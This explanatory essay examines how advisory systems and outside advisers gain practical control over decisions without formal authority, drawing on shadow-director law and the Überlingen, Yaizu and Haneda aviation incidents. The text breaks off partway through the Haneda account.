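# Control without formal authority: how advisory systems and outside advice shape decisions, and how investigators attribute control after incidents

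## When advice becomes control

In many organisations, one party has the right to make a decision, while another supplies the warning, score, ranking or recommendation on which it is based. The first party has formal authority, a right recognised by law, contract or procedure to decide or give orders. The second party's output is advisory, so the recipient is formally free to refuse it unless a rule requires otherwise. An adviser can still have de facto control if its advice determines the outcome in practice, with or without the right to decide. This problem arises in cockpits, on ships' bridges, in power grid control rooms and in insurance offices. It matters most after an accident or a disputed decision, when investigators and courts have to work out who was actually in control.

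In a hypothetical benefits office, a clerk reviews applications that a computer program has already marked "grant" or "refuse". The clerk is free to reject any recommendation, but must write a justification for each rejection, while accepting takes only a click. The office allows 20 seconds per file, so a seven-hour day covers 1,260 files. If a justification takes five minutes, rejecting one recommendation in twenty would add more than five hours of work to the day. The program's output therefore determines nearly all the decisions, even though the clerk signs them.

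### Authority, ability, control and responsibility

Engineers who design cars in which a driver and an automated system share the driving use four terms that are useful for describing this situation. Authority is what someone is allowed to do. Ability is the means and skill to see what is going on, choose a suitable action and carry it out, including resources such as time, tools and staff. Control is actual influence over a situation, so that it develops as the controlling party prefers. It normally requires a loop in which a person perceives the situation, selects an action, acts, and then perceives the result. Responsibility includes both the duty to deal with something beforehand and being held to account for it by others afterwards.

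The engineers' rule for a sound design is an ordering:

responsibility ≤ authority ≤ ability

People should not be responsible for more than they were allowed to decide, or be allowed to decide more than they can handle. Those who had more control should also carry more responsibility. The benefits office breaks this rule. The clerk has full authority and responsibility but little control, because a lack of time leaves the clerk with little ability. In the extreme case, a machine performs the whole task while a person keeps all the responsibility.

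Designers sometimes knowingly give people authority they can barely use. In HAVEit, a European research project on highly automated vehicles, the car could take over in an emergency that left the driver too little time to react. Liability and regulatory rules at the time required that a driver could always override the automation, so the driver kept the right to take back control even in these emergencies, despite having almost no ability to use it.

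Beliefs about who is in control can also be wrong. If the driver thinks the car is steering but the car's software leaves steering to the driver, nobody steers. If both try to steer, they may work against each other.

The scheme also separates the authority to control from the authority to change who controls. In the benefits office, managers set the 20-second limit and the justification rule, not the clerk or the program, and those two choices determined how much control the clerk would have. An inquiry that looked only at the clerk and the screen would miss the managers' choices.

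### Five routes from advice to control

The European Data Protection Supervisor, the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions, warned in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that putting a person into an automated process does not by itself guarantee effective oversight. The person must also be realistically able to depart from the system's recommendation. Advice can become control in at least five ways.

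The simplest way for advice to become control is for the person receiving it to have too little time to check it. A control-room operator with two minutes before a plant shuts down will follow the diagnosis on the screen. Johnsen and Park (2025), in *Meaningful human control in digitalization, automation/AI, and remote oversight*, estimate that a person can need 10 minutes to observe, understand and act correctly in a crisis. That figure is rough and varies with the task, but many warning systems leave far less time.

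Sometimes only the adviser has the information. A householder agrees to replace a boiler because only the engineer has seen inside it. More time would not help much, because the householder has nothing to check the advice against. An official is in the same position when they see a risk score but not the records behind it, or only the data the algorithm has already used. The Dutch data protection authority addressed this in guidance in July 2025. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*, the guidance requires human assessors to consider all relevant factors, including those outside the algorithm's inputs.

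Advice can also become control when refusing it brings penalties or extra work. For example, a nurse may have to fill in a form and telephone a consultant to depart from a triage score, but not to follow it. The risk of blame can add to the pressure, because people who follow bad advice can point to it afterwards, a defence they lose if they override the advice and turn out to be wrong.

The adviser may also choose the options or their order. A manager chooses freely among five job candidates after a program has screened out two hundred others. Order can matter just as much when time or capacity runs out. If a food inspector working down a list sorted by risk runs out of time, the restaurants at the bottom are never inspected. A sequencing system, which sets when or in what order aircraft, ships or other users get a shared resource, has this kind of influence even if it never recommends a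 decision.

The last way advice becomes control is through habit. A pharmacist who has seen nine hundred correct dosage suggestions may stop recalculating before accepting the next one. Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking. It produces errors of commission, in which a person follows a wrong recommendation, and errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it. Frequent acceptance does not prove bias, because a careful reviewer working with a very good system would also accept almost everything. Researchers need experiments to tell the two apart.

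Advice usually becomes control by several routes at once. The clerk has too little time and faces consequences for refusing, and after a few weeks will probably follow the advice out of habit. When the Dutch authority consulted on its guidance, it gave time constraints and an unclear system as examples of things that can affect a decision's outcome, and it warned against merely symbolic human intervention, according to Privacy-Web's *Consultatie betekenisvolle menselijke tussenkomst bij algoritmische besluitvorming*.

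### What the levels-of-automation scale leaves out

Engineers often describe the division of work between people and machines with a scale of ten levels. The standard reference is *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000), which builds on earlier work by Sheridan and Verplank. At level 1 the computer offers no assistance. At level 4 it suggests one course of action, at level 5 it carries out that suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto before it acts. At level 10 it decides and acts without involving the person. The model separates four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A system can therefore be highly automated in gathering data but leave the choice of action entirely to its operator. The model was meant to help designers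 decide which functions to automate and how far.

The benefits program is at about level 5, since it makes a recommendation and carries it out when the clerk clicks. It would still be at level 5 if the clerk had an hour for each file and could reject a recommendation with one click. The scale ranks functions by how much of the work the machine performs and ignores how hard it is for the clerk to refuse. Level 6 comes closest to including this because it has a time limit, but a system that allows ten seconds for a veto gets the same rank as one that allows ten minutes. That difference may be the most important fact about the system for someone trying to establish who controlled a decision.

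### An older answer: the shadow director

Company law dealt with this problem long before it arose with computers. A company's directors have the formal authority to run it, but they sometimes do what an outsider tells them. British law has had a definition covering such outsiders since 1917 (Witney, 2016, *Duties owed by shadow directors*), although the label "shadow director" came later. Section 251 of the Companies Act 2006 now defines a shadow director as anyone whose "directions or instructions" the company's directors are in the habit of following.

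The English Court of Appeal explained how to apply this test in *Secretary of State for Trade and Industry v Deverill and another*, decided in 2000. Lord Justice Morritt held that the purpose was to identify people, other than professional advisers, with "real influence" in a company's affairs, even if that influence does not extend to everything the company does. Advice can count as a direction or instruction, because all three involve guidance, and what the parties called a communication is not decisive. In most cases, he thought, proving the communication and its consequence would be enough. A board that considers each instruction, rather than obeying mechanically, can still have a shadow director if it habitually follows those instructions.

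In an Australian case on similar wording, quoted in Vistra's *The Deverell case*, Justice Finn asked where "the focus of effective decision-making" lay. The evidence can be routine. Solicitors Journal's *Cavendish IP Solutions v On and On Consultants* describes a company that held no board meetings and kept no record of its decisions, and whose appointed director followed orders. Another man, whom the court found to be a shadow director, decided which creditors to pay, instructed the solicitors and eventually directed the company into liquidation.

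Under section 251, a person does not become a shadow director "by reason only" that the directors act on advice given in a professional capacity. Without this exception, any solicitor or accountant whose clients consistently followed their advice would risk taking on a director's liabilities, and directors would find it harder to get advice. The word "only" limits the protection, since an adviser who also gives orders on other matters can still fall within the definition. Similar exceptions cover people exercising a function under legislation and ministers giving guidance in that capacity.

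Witney stresses that the test is hard to meet. The directors must habitually follow the outsider, and the outsider must control all of them or at least a governing majority. Lenders have generally not met the test, even when a company depended on their money. In one case the judge thought it significant that the lenders were defending their own interests and that the directors were "quite free to take the offer or leave it".

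*Lenders in the shade* (Burrow, 2011) describes a dispute between Apple and Buzzle, an Australian retailer of Apple products, that shows how far that reasoning can extend. Apple supplied Buzzle with stock on credit and held a charge over its assets. When Apple learned of Buzzle's cash-flow trouble, it installed one of its senior finance officers to advise the company, and both sides agreed that Buzzle's directors generally followed his advice. Buzzle went into liquidation, and its liquidators argued that Apple and the officer had been shadow directors while it traded insolvently. The New South Wales Court of Appeal disagreed in 2011. It held that imposing conditions on a commercial deal does not make someone a shadow director, even if the company feels it has no choice but to comply, because the directors are still free to judge whether complying serves the company, and the law expects them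 to do so.

The court also required a causal link. If a company does what it already intended to do, an outsider's request for it does not necessarily make the outsider a shadow director. This requirement is sensible for any claim that advice controlled a decision. The ruling on commercial pressure is less useful outside company law. It treats the directors' freedom to refuse as decisive and gives little weight to the consequences of refusing, which are what made the clerk's freedom a formality. The court had a reason for drawing the line there, since lenders who risked liability whenever they set firm terms might stop lending to companies in difficulty. That is a reason to limit liability, but it does not help establish who determined what Buzzle did.

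Even when someone meets the definition of a shadow director, the legal consequences have been uncertain. In 2005 Mr Justice Lewison doubted that meeting the definition was enough to impose a director's full duties of loyalty. Mr Justice Newey took a stricter view in 2013 and held that shadow directors owe duties at least in relation to the instructions they give. Parliament adjusted the rules in 2015, but Witney argues that the change left the position far from clear. The definition also applies only to persons, so a warning device or a scoring program cannot be a shadow director. Responsibility for its output has to lie with the people and organisations that built it, configured it or told others to follow it.

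### Four questions for every case

The engineering scheme and the company-law test point to four questions, which apply equally to a human adviser and a machine.

1. Who had the right to decide? Laws, contracts and procedures usually give the answer, though two of them may conflict.
2. Whose output fixed the action? This calls for a comparison with what would have happened if the advice had been different or absent.
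3. What would refusal have cost? The cost may be time, money, extra work, blame or physical danger, and it may fall on someone other than the person deciding.
4. Who held the relevant information? A person who could not have known that the advice was wrong is in a different position from one who had the contrary evidence at hand.

The clerk has the formal authority to decide, but the program controls the decision in practice, because rejecting its recommendation means spending five minutes per file writing a justification. If the office dropped the justification rule, the program would probably no longer control the decision. Someone who can see both the full application and the program's workings is most likely to spot a bad recommendation.

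### Safety investigations and courts

Two kinds of institution try to answer such questions after the event, for different purposes. A safety investigation is an official inquiry that looks for causes to prevent a recurrence. The international rules for civil aviation, in Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, make prevention its sole objective and exclude apportioning blame or liability. Investigators therefore have good reason to look beyond the last person who touched the controls. Johnsen and Park, drawing on the practice of the Norwegian and Australian investigation agencies, trace an accident from the events through local conditions and safety barriers to the organisation and its regulator. They warn against using "human error" as a shortcut that ends the analysis too early.

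Such inquiries depend on people being willing to talk. EU aviation law supports this with the principle of "just culture". As Johnsen and Park describe it, front-line staff do not face punishment for actions or decisions that fit their training and experience, but the protection does not cover gross negligence, wilful violations or destructive acts.

A court assigns liability by applying a legal test to the evidence that the parties to a dispute bring, then deciding whether one of them broke a duty and what follows from that. It may find one party liable although many others contributed to the harm, and it may clear a party that had a good deal of influence. For example, the court that found Apple not liable as a shadow director for Buzzle's insolvent trading did not deny that Buzzle's directors generally did what Apple's finance officer advised. Similarly, a safety report that lists a misleading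 warning among the causes of a crash does not make the manufacturer liable.

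## Überlingen 2002: a cockpit warning against a controller's instruction

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian passenger jet and a cargo jet collided over Überlingen, a German town on Lake Constance, killing all 71 people on board. In the last minute before the collision, an air traffic controller told the passenger jet's crew to descend, while a collision-avoidance device in their cockpit announced "climb". They descended, and so did the cargo jet's crew, whose own device had announced "descend".

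The fullest account of the accident is *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's air accident investigation bureau, the BFU. Each captain had formal authority over his aircraft, but neither worked out the manoeuvre himself, since one followed the controller's instruction and the other followed the cockpit warning.

### How TCAS II works

Controllers on the ground normally keep aircraft apart. Where the two jets met, the minimum separation was 1,000 feet vertically or, with the radar fully working, five nautical miles horizontally. The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS II), an on-board computer that works independently of ground equipment, is a last defence if this separation fails. International rules call this kind of system ACAS.

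TCAS relies on transponders, radio devices that reply automatically when another station interrogates them. The computer sends an interrogation, and the other aircraft's transponder replies with its altitude. The delay before the reply gives the distance, and a directional antenna gives the bearing. By comparing successive replies, the computer works out how fast the aircraft are closing. Ladkin (2004), in *Causal Analysis of the ACAS/TCAS Sociotechnical System*, gives the basic calculation, which later versions of TCAS refine:

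τ = R / (−dR/dt)

R is the distance between the two aircraft, and dR/dt is its rate of change, which is negative when they are approaching each other. τ is the estimated time to their closest approach. Thirty-six seconds before they collided, the two jets were 7.11 nautical miles apart and closing at about 710 knots, which gives a τ of 36 seconds.

Above 20,000 feet, TCAS issues a traffic advisory, a synthetic voice announcing "traffic, traffic", about 48 seconds before the aircraft would be closest. The pilots look for the other aircraft but do not manoeuvre on that warning alone. At about 35 seconds, TCAS issues a resolution advisory, such as "climb, climb" or "descend, descend". The pilot flying should react within five seconds and reach a climb or descent rate of 1,500 feet per minute. If the danger persists, TCAS can increase the rate to 2,500 feet per minute or reverse the direction.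 It gives no warning if the aircraft are far enough apart in height, and for two aircraft in level flight Ladkin puts the limits at 850 feet for a traffic advisory and 700 feet for a resolution advisory.

When both aircraft carry TCAS, the two computers coordinate by radio so that one crew gets "climb" and the other "descend". At Überlingen the cargo jet's crew got "descend" because their aircraft was lower, by only about 50 feet. TCAS did not move the controls, so avoiding a collision depended on both crews. It also did not send its advisories to the controller, who could learn of them only if a pilot reported them by radio.

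### The last minute

The passenger jet was a Bashkirian Airlines Tupolev Tu-154M flying from Moscow to Barcelona with 60 passengers and nine crew. The cargo jet was a DHL Boeing 757 flying from Bergamo to Brussels with two pilots. They were converging at right angles at 36,000 feet over Germany, in airspace that Skyguide, the Swiss air traffic control company, controlled from Zurich.

Five people sat in the Tu-154's cockpit. A commander was flying the plane to Barcelona under supervision. An instructor, also the airline's chief pilot, sat on his right and handled the radio. A copilot with no duties on this flight sat behind them. The airline's paperwork named the supervised commander as pilot-in-command, but an instruction from the aviation ministry named the instructor. The BFU concluded that the instructor had been in command.

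Investigators reconstructed what followed from the flight recorders, the radio recordings and the memory of the Tu-154's TCAS computer. Times are in UTC, two hours behind local time.

| Time | Seconds left | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | 50 | TCAS issues a traffic advisory in both aircraft. |
| 21:34:49 | 43 | The controller begins telling the Tu-154 crew to descend to 35,000 feet quickly because of crossing traffic. The instructor orders a descent before he finishes. |
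| 21:34:56 | 36 | TCAS issues "climb" in the Tu-154 and "descend" in the Boeing. The Tu-154's flying pilot is pushing the control column forward. |
| 21:34:58 | 34 | The Boeing's captain has switched off the autopilot and is starting down. |
| 21:34:59 | 33 | The Tu-154's copilot points out that TCAS is announcing "climb". The instructor replies that the controller is guiding them down. |
| 21:35:02 | 30 | The Tu-154's flying pilot pulls the column back, and the descent stops steepening. |
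| 21:35:03 | 29 | The controller repeats his instruction, and the instructor acknowledges it. Two seconds later the flying pilot pushes the column forward again. |
| 21:35:10 | 22 | TCAS issues "increase descent" in the Boeing. |
| 21:35:12 | 20 | The controller tells the Tu-154 crew that the other aircraft is at their two o'clock, to the right. It is at ten o'clock, to the left. |
| 21:35:19 | 13 | The Boeing's crew report a "TCAS descent". The controller does not hear them. |
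| 21:35:24 | 8 | TCAS issues "increase climb" in the Tu-154, and the copilot points it out again. |
| 21:35:32 | 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet. |

The controller's instruction to descend came seven seconds before TCAS announced "climb". The Tu-154's crew were probably expecting to manoeuvre after the traffic advisory, and they had begun to descend before the TCAS warning. The copilot's objection might have changed the outcome, but the crew were so occupied with the disagreement that nobody acknowledged the controller's first message. The controller therefore repeated it, which ended their discussion. The BFU described the instructor's decision as autocratic and thought it could have made the others less willing to speak up.

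The Boeing's captain was on the same radio frequency and could have heard the controller tell the other crew to descend. He was the only person who could have known that both aircraft were about to descend. But his own advisory sounded during the last second of that message, and the BFU thought it highly probable that he turned his attention to it at once. His copilot had gone to the lavatory at the back of the cockpit and had not yet put his headset back on.

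### The control room in Zurich

Two controllers had started the night shift, but at about 21:15 one went to rest in a lounge out of calling distance. Zurich's controllers had worked this way for years, and although no official procedure allowed it, managers knew about it and tolerated it. The man who stayed had to do the work of a radar controller, a planning controller and, in part, a supervisor. His only colleague on the shift was an assistant with no qualification to control traffic.

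That night technicians were also changing how Skyguide divided the upper airspace. The work put the radar display into a fallback mode without its visual conflict alert, and the written notices did not clearly describe these effects. An audible alert still sounded at 21:35:00, but nobody in the room heard it. By then both crews had received their resolution advisories.

The technicians had also switched off the main telephone lines to neighbouring centres, and the backup system had a fault. When a delayed Airbus needed to land at Friedrichshafen, the controller tried seven times to telephone the airport. He was handling the Airbus on a different frequency, at a workstation next to the one he used for the two jets. A systems manager in the room could have suggested another way to make contact, but the controller did not know the manager was still on duty.

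A conflict alert went off at the neighbouring centre in Karlsruhe at 21:33:24. From 21:33:36, controllers there tried eleven times to telephone Zurich but never got through. The BFU calculated that the Zurich controller would have had to order the descent by 21:33:49 to keep the aircraft 1,000 feet apart. Karlsruhe's first call came only 13 seconds before that deadline, but a working line could still have given Zurich over a minute of extra warning.

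The Karlsruhe controllers had the information but no authority over either aircraft. They could have broadcast a warning on the international emergency frequency, but the rules required them to coordinate first with the responsible controller, whom they could not reach. The BFU agreed with their decision not to broadcast. It thought a broadcast would have caused confusion and very probably would not have prevented the collision.

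Once the Zurich controller saw the Tu-154 descending, he considered the problem solved and returned to the Airbus. His radar picture refreshed only every 12 seconds and did not show the Boeing's descent until 21:35:24. He was giving instructions without knowing that TCAS had already told a crew that was following them to do the opposite.

### Contradictory rules

The crews had no single clear rule for choosing between a controller's instruction and a TCAS advisory. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets worldwide standards, stated in its flight procedures that TCAS was there to "assist" pilots and that nothing in the procedures should stop a captain from exercising his "best judgement and full authority". ICAO also warned pilots against manoeuvring opposite to an advisory, but that warning was in an attachment to a largely technical volume on radar and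 communications.

The Tu-154M's manual was inconsistent. It described watching the sky and following the controller's instructions as the most important means of avoiding a collision, with TCAS as an additional instrument. The heading of one table presented the TCAS actions as a recommendation to the crew. But another page prohibited any manoeuvre contrary to a TCAS advisory. The manufacturer's guide to TCAS called the system a "backup" to air traffic control, which a reader could take to mean that the controller came first. The guide also required pilots to follow a resolution advisory unless they invoked emergency authority.

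Training did not make up for this. The Tu-154's pilots had passed a TCAS course, but their airline had no simulator equipped with TCAS, and it said they had never received a real TCAS warning. The Boeing's pilots had practised with TCAS in a simulator, but never with an advisory that conflicted with a controller's instruction.

Russian rules also favored a descent. When two aircraft met at the same level, a captain who saw the other on his left was to descend, and the Boeing was on the Tu-154's left. These rules did not apply in German airspace, and the BFU thought right-of-way rules had no practical importance in the accident because neither crew could judge the other's path in the dark. Ladkin suggests that the Russian rule could still have shaped the crew's habits.

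### Why the BFU wanted every crew to obey

The BFU named two immediate causes: the controller noticed the conflict too late, and the Tu-154's crew followed his instruction to descend and kept descending after TCAS had advised a climb. It also named three systemic causes: the rules for TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory, Skyguide's management did not ensure that controllers staffed every open workstation at night, and management tolerated leaving only one controller on duty.

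Chris Johnson's *Review of the BFU Überlingen Accident Report* (2004), written for Eurocontrol, the European air traffic management organisation, largely accepted these causes. However, it found that the BFU had given little insight into how Skyguide should have assessed the risks of the technical work before it began. This omission matters for the question of control because whoever planned the work had removed several of the controller's means of noticing an error.

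The BFU's main argument about TCAS was that pilots must always follow a resolution advisory. TCAS issues one only when the usual protection has failed, and a crew that stops to consult the controller may use up the time it needs. Pilots also have no better information than TCAS does. Most importantly, each advisory relies on the other crew doing something different. Eurocontrol's simulations showed that the two jets would have passed safely if both crews had followed their first advisories accurately.

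The Boeing's descent supports this. Its crew correctly followed TCAS and descended into the Tu-154. If they had ignored TCAS and stayed level, the Tu-154 would have passed underneath, about 600 feet below them by Ladkin's estimate, although the BFU's altitudes suggest about 1,100. The aircraft would therefore have missed each other if both crews had obeyed TCAS, or if both had disregarded it and done as the controller wanted. They collided because the Boeing's crew obeyed TCAS while the Tu-154's crew followed the controller.

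This shows that crews need a common rule, but not that the rule should favour TCAS. A rule that always favoured the controller would also have saved both aircraft that night. The reason to favour TCAS is that by the time a resolution advisory sounds, the controller has often already missed something and may be looking at a radar picture several seconds old. TCAS recalculates every second and coordinates both manoeuvres.

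### Ladkin's case against compulsory obedience

Ladkin, of Bielefeld University, disagreed that crews should be required to obey TCAS advisories. Using a test from Why-Because Analysis, an accident-investigation method, he concluded that the use of TCAS was a necessary causal factor, since the collision would not have happened without the Boeing's advisory. This is compatible with the BFU's finding that the equipment worked as designed, because Ladkin regarded the crews as part of the avoidance system, and one crew did not do what the designers expected.

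Ladkin then asked what an ideally rational captain of the Tu-154 could have concluded. The controller had reported traffic at two o'clock, but the crew could see the Boeing's lights, and its symbol on their TCAS display, at ten o'clock. Such a captain could therefore infer that there were two other aircraft, one of which TCAS could not detect. The controller apparently knew where the unseen aircraft was and wanted the Tu-154 to descend, so climbing might mean flying into it. Descending towards the Boeing, which the crew could at least see, might be safer. Ladkin stresses that this reasoning was open to the captain and does not claim that he followed it.

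The timing weakens this explanation of Überlingen. The controller gave the wrong position about 16 seconds after the crew had started down, so the error cannot justify their original decision to descend. At most, it gave them a reason to continue. The BFU found that it confused the crew and led the instructor to search the wrong part of the sky.

Ladkin also argues that descending was the only choice consistent with all the crew's procedures, once their exceptions were taken into account. His list of procedures leaves out the page of the Tu-154M manual that prohibited manoeuvres against an advisory. German guidance, which he does list, also told pilots never to manoeuvre opposite to an advisory, even if they had decided not to follow it. His simpler first finding, that no choice satisfied every rule as written, is more convincing. Climbing would have gone against the manual's ranking of the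 controller above TCAS, and descending went against its ban on manoeuvres contrary to an advisory.

Ladkin thought it premature to require crews to obey TCAS before anyone knew when its logic would fail, and this general objection is harder to dismiss. TCAS cannot detect an aircraft without a working transponder, but a controller may know about one. A crew that obeys TCAS could then climb towards an aircraft that the controller is trying to help them avoid. Researchers had also proved the TCAS logic correct for encounters between two aircraft, but not for all encounters between three.

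Überlingen exposed a weakness in that logic. TCAS could reverse an advisory only after the aircraft were more than 100 feet apart in the new direction. The two jets stayed at nearly the same altitude as they descended, so TCAS issued no reversal. Engineers had developed a modification, CP 112, before the accident. Eurocontrol's analysis indicated that CP 112 would have reversed the Boeing's advisory and provided enough separation if the crew had followed the new advisory.

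These objections justify exceptions and better software, but not leaving the choice entirely to each captain. A pilot with about 35 seconds usually cannot tell whether the situation is one of Ladkin's rare cases. The other crew is also relying on that pilot to follow the advisory.

### How the advisory gained precedence

In October 2002, before publishing its final report, the BFU recommended that ICAO require pilots to follow TCAS advisories even against a controller's instruction. ICAO changed its flight procedures in November 2003 to give the advisory precedence in such a conflict. In May 2004 the BFU was still asking for clearer wording across ICAO's documents.

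The EU's common rules of the air now contain the same principle. Pilots must respond immediately to a resolution advisory, even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction to manoeuvre, and must not manoeuvre in the opposite direction. The main exception is when following the advisory would endanger the aircraft. Although it is still called an advisory, a crew may no longer refuse it simply because they trust the controller more.

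An advisory also reduces the controller's authority. Even before the accident, ICAO's procedures barred controllers from changing an aircraft's path once its pilot had reported following an advisory. The weakness was the delay between the advisory and the report, which was 23 seconds at Überlingen. Ladkin suggested sending the advisory to controllers automatically, and the BFU recommended the same in 2004.

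TCAS II version 7.1, which Europe required on existing airliners by December 2015, also improved the logic for reversing its advisories when two aircraft climb or descend together. This gives a crew that follows its advisory a better chance of avoiding a collision when the other crew does not.

TCAS does not issue resolution advisories near the ground, where an instruction to descend could cause a crash, so the rule that it overrides a controller cannot help there. The Tu-154M's manual put the limit at about 900 feet in descent and 1,100 feet in a climb. On 29 January 2025, an American Airlines regional jet and a US Army helicopter collided at roughly 300 feet near Reagan Washington National Airport, killing 67 people. The jet's TCAS had issued a traffic advisory about 20 seconds earlier, but it could not issue a resolution advisory at that height.

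### The Japanese near-collision of 2001

The same conflict had nearly caused a far larger disaster 17 months before Überlingen. On 31 January 2001, two Japan Airlines aircraft, a Boeing 747 and a DC-10, were converging near Yaizu, south-west of Tokyo. A trainee controller meant to tell the DC-10's crew to descend but gave the 747's flight number, and her supervisor did not notice. TCAS then issued a "climb" advisory in the 747 and a "descend" advisory in the DC-10. The 747's captain kept descending as the controller had ordered, while the DC-10's crew followed TCAS and also descended. The pilots avoided a collision by sight at the last moment. The 747's violent manoeuvre injured about 100 people on board.

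Japanese safety investigators published their report on 12 July 2002, eleven days after Überlingen. Prosecutors later charged the trainee and the supervisor with causing injury through professional negligence. A Tokyo court acquitted both in 2006, but an appeal court convicted them in 2008 and gave them suspended prison sentences. Japan's Supreme Court upheld the convictions in October 2010.

The Supreme Court held that the captain's decision not to follow TCAS did not break the causal link between the controllers' mistake and the injuries. It reasoned that his decision was not abnormal in the circumstances and that the mistaken instruction had strongly influenced it. In effect, the court gave more weight to what had shaped the captain's choice than to his formal freedom to make it. That reasoning is easier to accept for 2001 than it would be today, because the rules at the time did not clearly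 require him to put TCAS first.

### Where the courts placed responsibility for Überlingen

The Zurich controller never stood trial. A man who had lost his wife and two children in the collision killed him in February 2004. Three months later, when the BFU published its report, the Swiss Federal Council acknowledged in *Investigation Report on the Überlingen aircraft accident* (2004) that people in Switzerland had also made mistakes, and the Swiss president apologised to his Russian counterpart. According to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*, Skyguide accepted that it had not run its controller training and safety management properly. Neither statement settled legal liability.

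Bashkirian Airlines sued Germany, although Skyguide, a Swiss company, had been controlling both aircraft. The German and Swiss air traffic services had arranged between themselves for Skyguide to control this part of German airspace. In July 2006 the regional court in Konstanz ruled that the arrangement had no valid legal basis. It held Germany liable for Skyguide's mistakes because Germany still had formal authority over the airspace and responsibility for controlling it. Germany appealed, and the two sides settled before the appeal court decided the legal questions.

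In September 2007 the Swiss criminal court in Bülach convicted four Skyguide employees of negligent homicide and acquitted four others. Three managers received suspended prison sentences and the fourth employee a fine. None of the four convicted had given the order to descend. The court held them responsible for the conditions in which a controller had been working alone, which is close to what the BFU called systemic causes. However, the court had to decide whether each person had broken a duty of care, which was outside the BFU's remit as a safety investigator.

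In Spain, relatives of the Tu-154's passengers sued Honeywell and ACSS, the companies behind the TCAS equipment. Courts in Barcelona held them liable, and Spain's Supreme Court upheld their liability in January 2015. The BFU's finding that TCAS had worked as designed was not a complete defence, because product liability also covers defects in a product's design and instructions. The BFU's report had described a reversal function that did not activate while both aircraft were descending, and a pilot's guide that called TCAS a backup to the controller.

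## Haneda 2024: a place in the queue taken as permission

Controllers often influence a flight by deciding its place in a queue. On 2 January 2024, a controller at Tokyo's Haneda Airport told a coast guard crew that they were first in line to take off. The crew entered the runway, although nobody had given them permission. An airliner landing on the same runway hit their plane, and five people died.

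### How an arrival queue works

At busy airports, a computer program called an arrival manager suggests the order in which aircraft should land. It uses each flight's position, speed and route to predict when the flight would reach the runway if nobody intervened. It then applies a minimum gap between consecutive landings. Because every aircraft leaves turbulent air behind it, the gap depends on the pair, and a light aircraft following a heavy one needs more time than in the reverse order.

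The program gives each flight a landing slot and shows the controller how long the flight must be delayed. The controller creates that delay by telling the pilots to fly more slowly, take a longer route or circle. Pilots normally hear these instructions but do not see the list of slots.

The first flight lands when it is due. For each flight after that:

landing time = the later of (due time) and (previous landing time + gap)

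delay = landing time − due time

Suppose flights A, B and C are due to land at 0, 40 and 80 seconds. B is heavy and C is light, so if B lands first, C must land at least 120 seconds later, but if C lands first, B can land 60 seconds later. Either can land 90 seconds after A.

| Order | Landing times (seconds) | B's delay | C's delay | Total delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0, 90, 210 | 50 | 130 | 180 |
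| A, C, B | 0, 90, 150 | 110 | 10 | 120 |

Landing C before B cuts the total delay by a minute, but B waits a minute longer than in the original order. A program set to minimise total delay would produce the order A, C, B, while one set to serve flights in the order they were due would produce A, B, C. Whoever chose the setting has largely decided which flight waits, even though the program has no authority over anyone. The controller can still move B forward, but that would change C's slot and possibly those of the flights behind it, so the controller might have to issue several new instructions at a busy time.

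### Asking another country to slow a flight

A flight that has to lose five minutes burns less fuel by cruising slowly than by circling near its destination. In Europe, however, a flight that needs to slow down is often still in another country's airspace, where controllers at the destination have no authority over it. Under cross-border arrival management, the destination's control centre asks the centre handling the flight to slow it down. In 2014 NATS, Britain's main air traffic control company, began asking neighbouring centres to slow flights up to 350 nautical miles from Heathrow.

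The controller handling the flight decides whether to comply, and can refuse if slowing the aircraft would bring it too close to the one behind or if other traffic is too heavy to manage. The pilot can also refuse an unsafe speed. Agreements between the centres usually set out what each can ask of the other.

When a foreign controller refuses, the flight arrives early and has to circle. This burns the airline's fuel and adds to the work of controllers at the destination, but it has very little effect on the foreign controller. The clerk in the benefits office had to take five minutes to justify each refusal, so the program had much more control over the clerk than a destination airport has over a foreign control centre.

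### Two queues for one runway

The coast guard plane at Haneda, a Dash 8 turboprop with six people on board, was taking relief supplies to Niigata after an earthquake the day before. The Japan Transport Safety Board's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Interim Report* (2024) describes a generator fault that delayed its departure by 40 minutes. The captain wanted to hurry, partly because he was thinking about how his crew would get home that night.

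One tower controller was handling both landings and take-offs on runway 34R. Two airliners were approaching about seven nautical miles apart. The first was Japan Airlines Flight 516, an Airbus A350 with 379 people on board. The controller had room for one take-off between the landings. A long-haul jet was further ahead in the taxi queue, but its wake might have disturbed the second landing, so the controller chose the coast guard plane. An arrival manager might put one aircraft ahead of another for much the same reason.

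Four departing aircraft were taxiing ahead of the coast guard plane. To get it past them, the controller sent it to C5, an entrance partway along the runway, instead of C1 at the end. This was routine at Haneda. Over ten days in 2022, 593 aircraft took off from C5, or 26.7% of departures from that runway.

At 17:45:14 the controller told the crew, "Number one, taxi to holding point C5." A holding point is the place on a taxiway where an aircraft stops before the runway. The controller, rather than a computer, had worked out the order and issued the number by radio.

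"Number one" meant first among the departing aircraft. Controllers at Haneda numbered landings and take-offs separately and did not give pilots a combined sequence for the runway, so the coast guard plane was second in line to use it.

| Planned order on the runway | Aircraft | What the controller had told its crew |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Flight 516, landing | Cleared to land |
| 2 | Coast guard plane, taking off | "Number one", taxi to holding point C5 |
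| 3 | Second airliner, landing | Continue approach, second to land |
| 4 | Long-haul jet, taking off | Taxi to holding point C1 |
| 5 | Another departing aircraft | "Number three", taxi to holding point C1 |

The controllers' manual had a standard phrase for telling pilots their place in the landing order and which aircraft to follow, but none for the take-off order. It also allowed controllers to set aside first come, first served when that made better use of the runway, so crews waiting to take off could not know their place unless a controller told them.

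### What the coast guard crew understood

The first officer repeated the instruction correctly. The captain then said "Number one" and "C5" and called for the before-take-off checklist, which coast guard crews were supposed to run only after receiving permission to enter the runway. The plane crossed the holding line at 17:46:13 and stopped on the runway about half a minute later, facing away from the approaching airliner.

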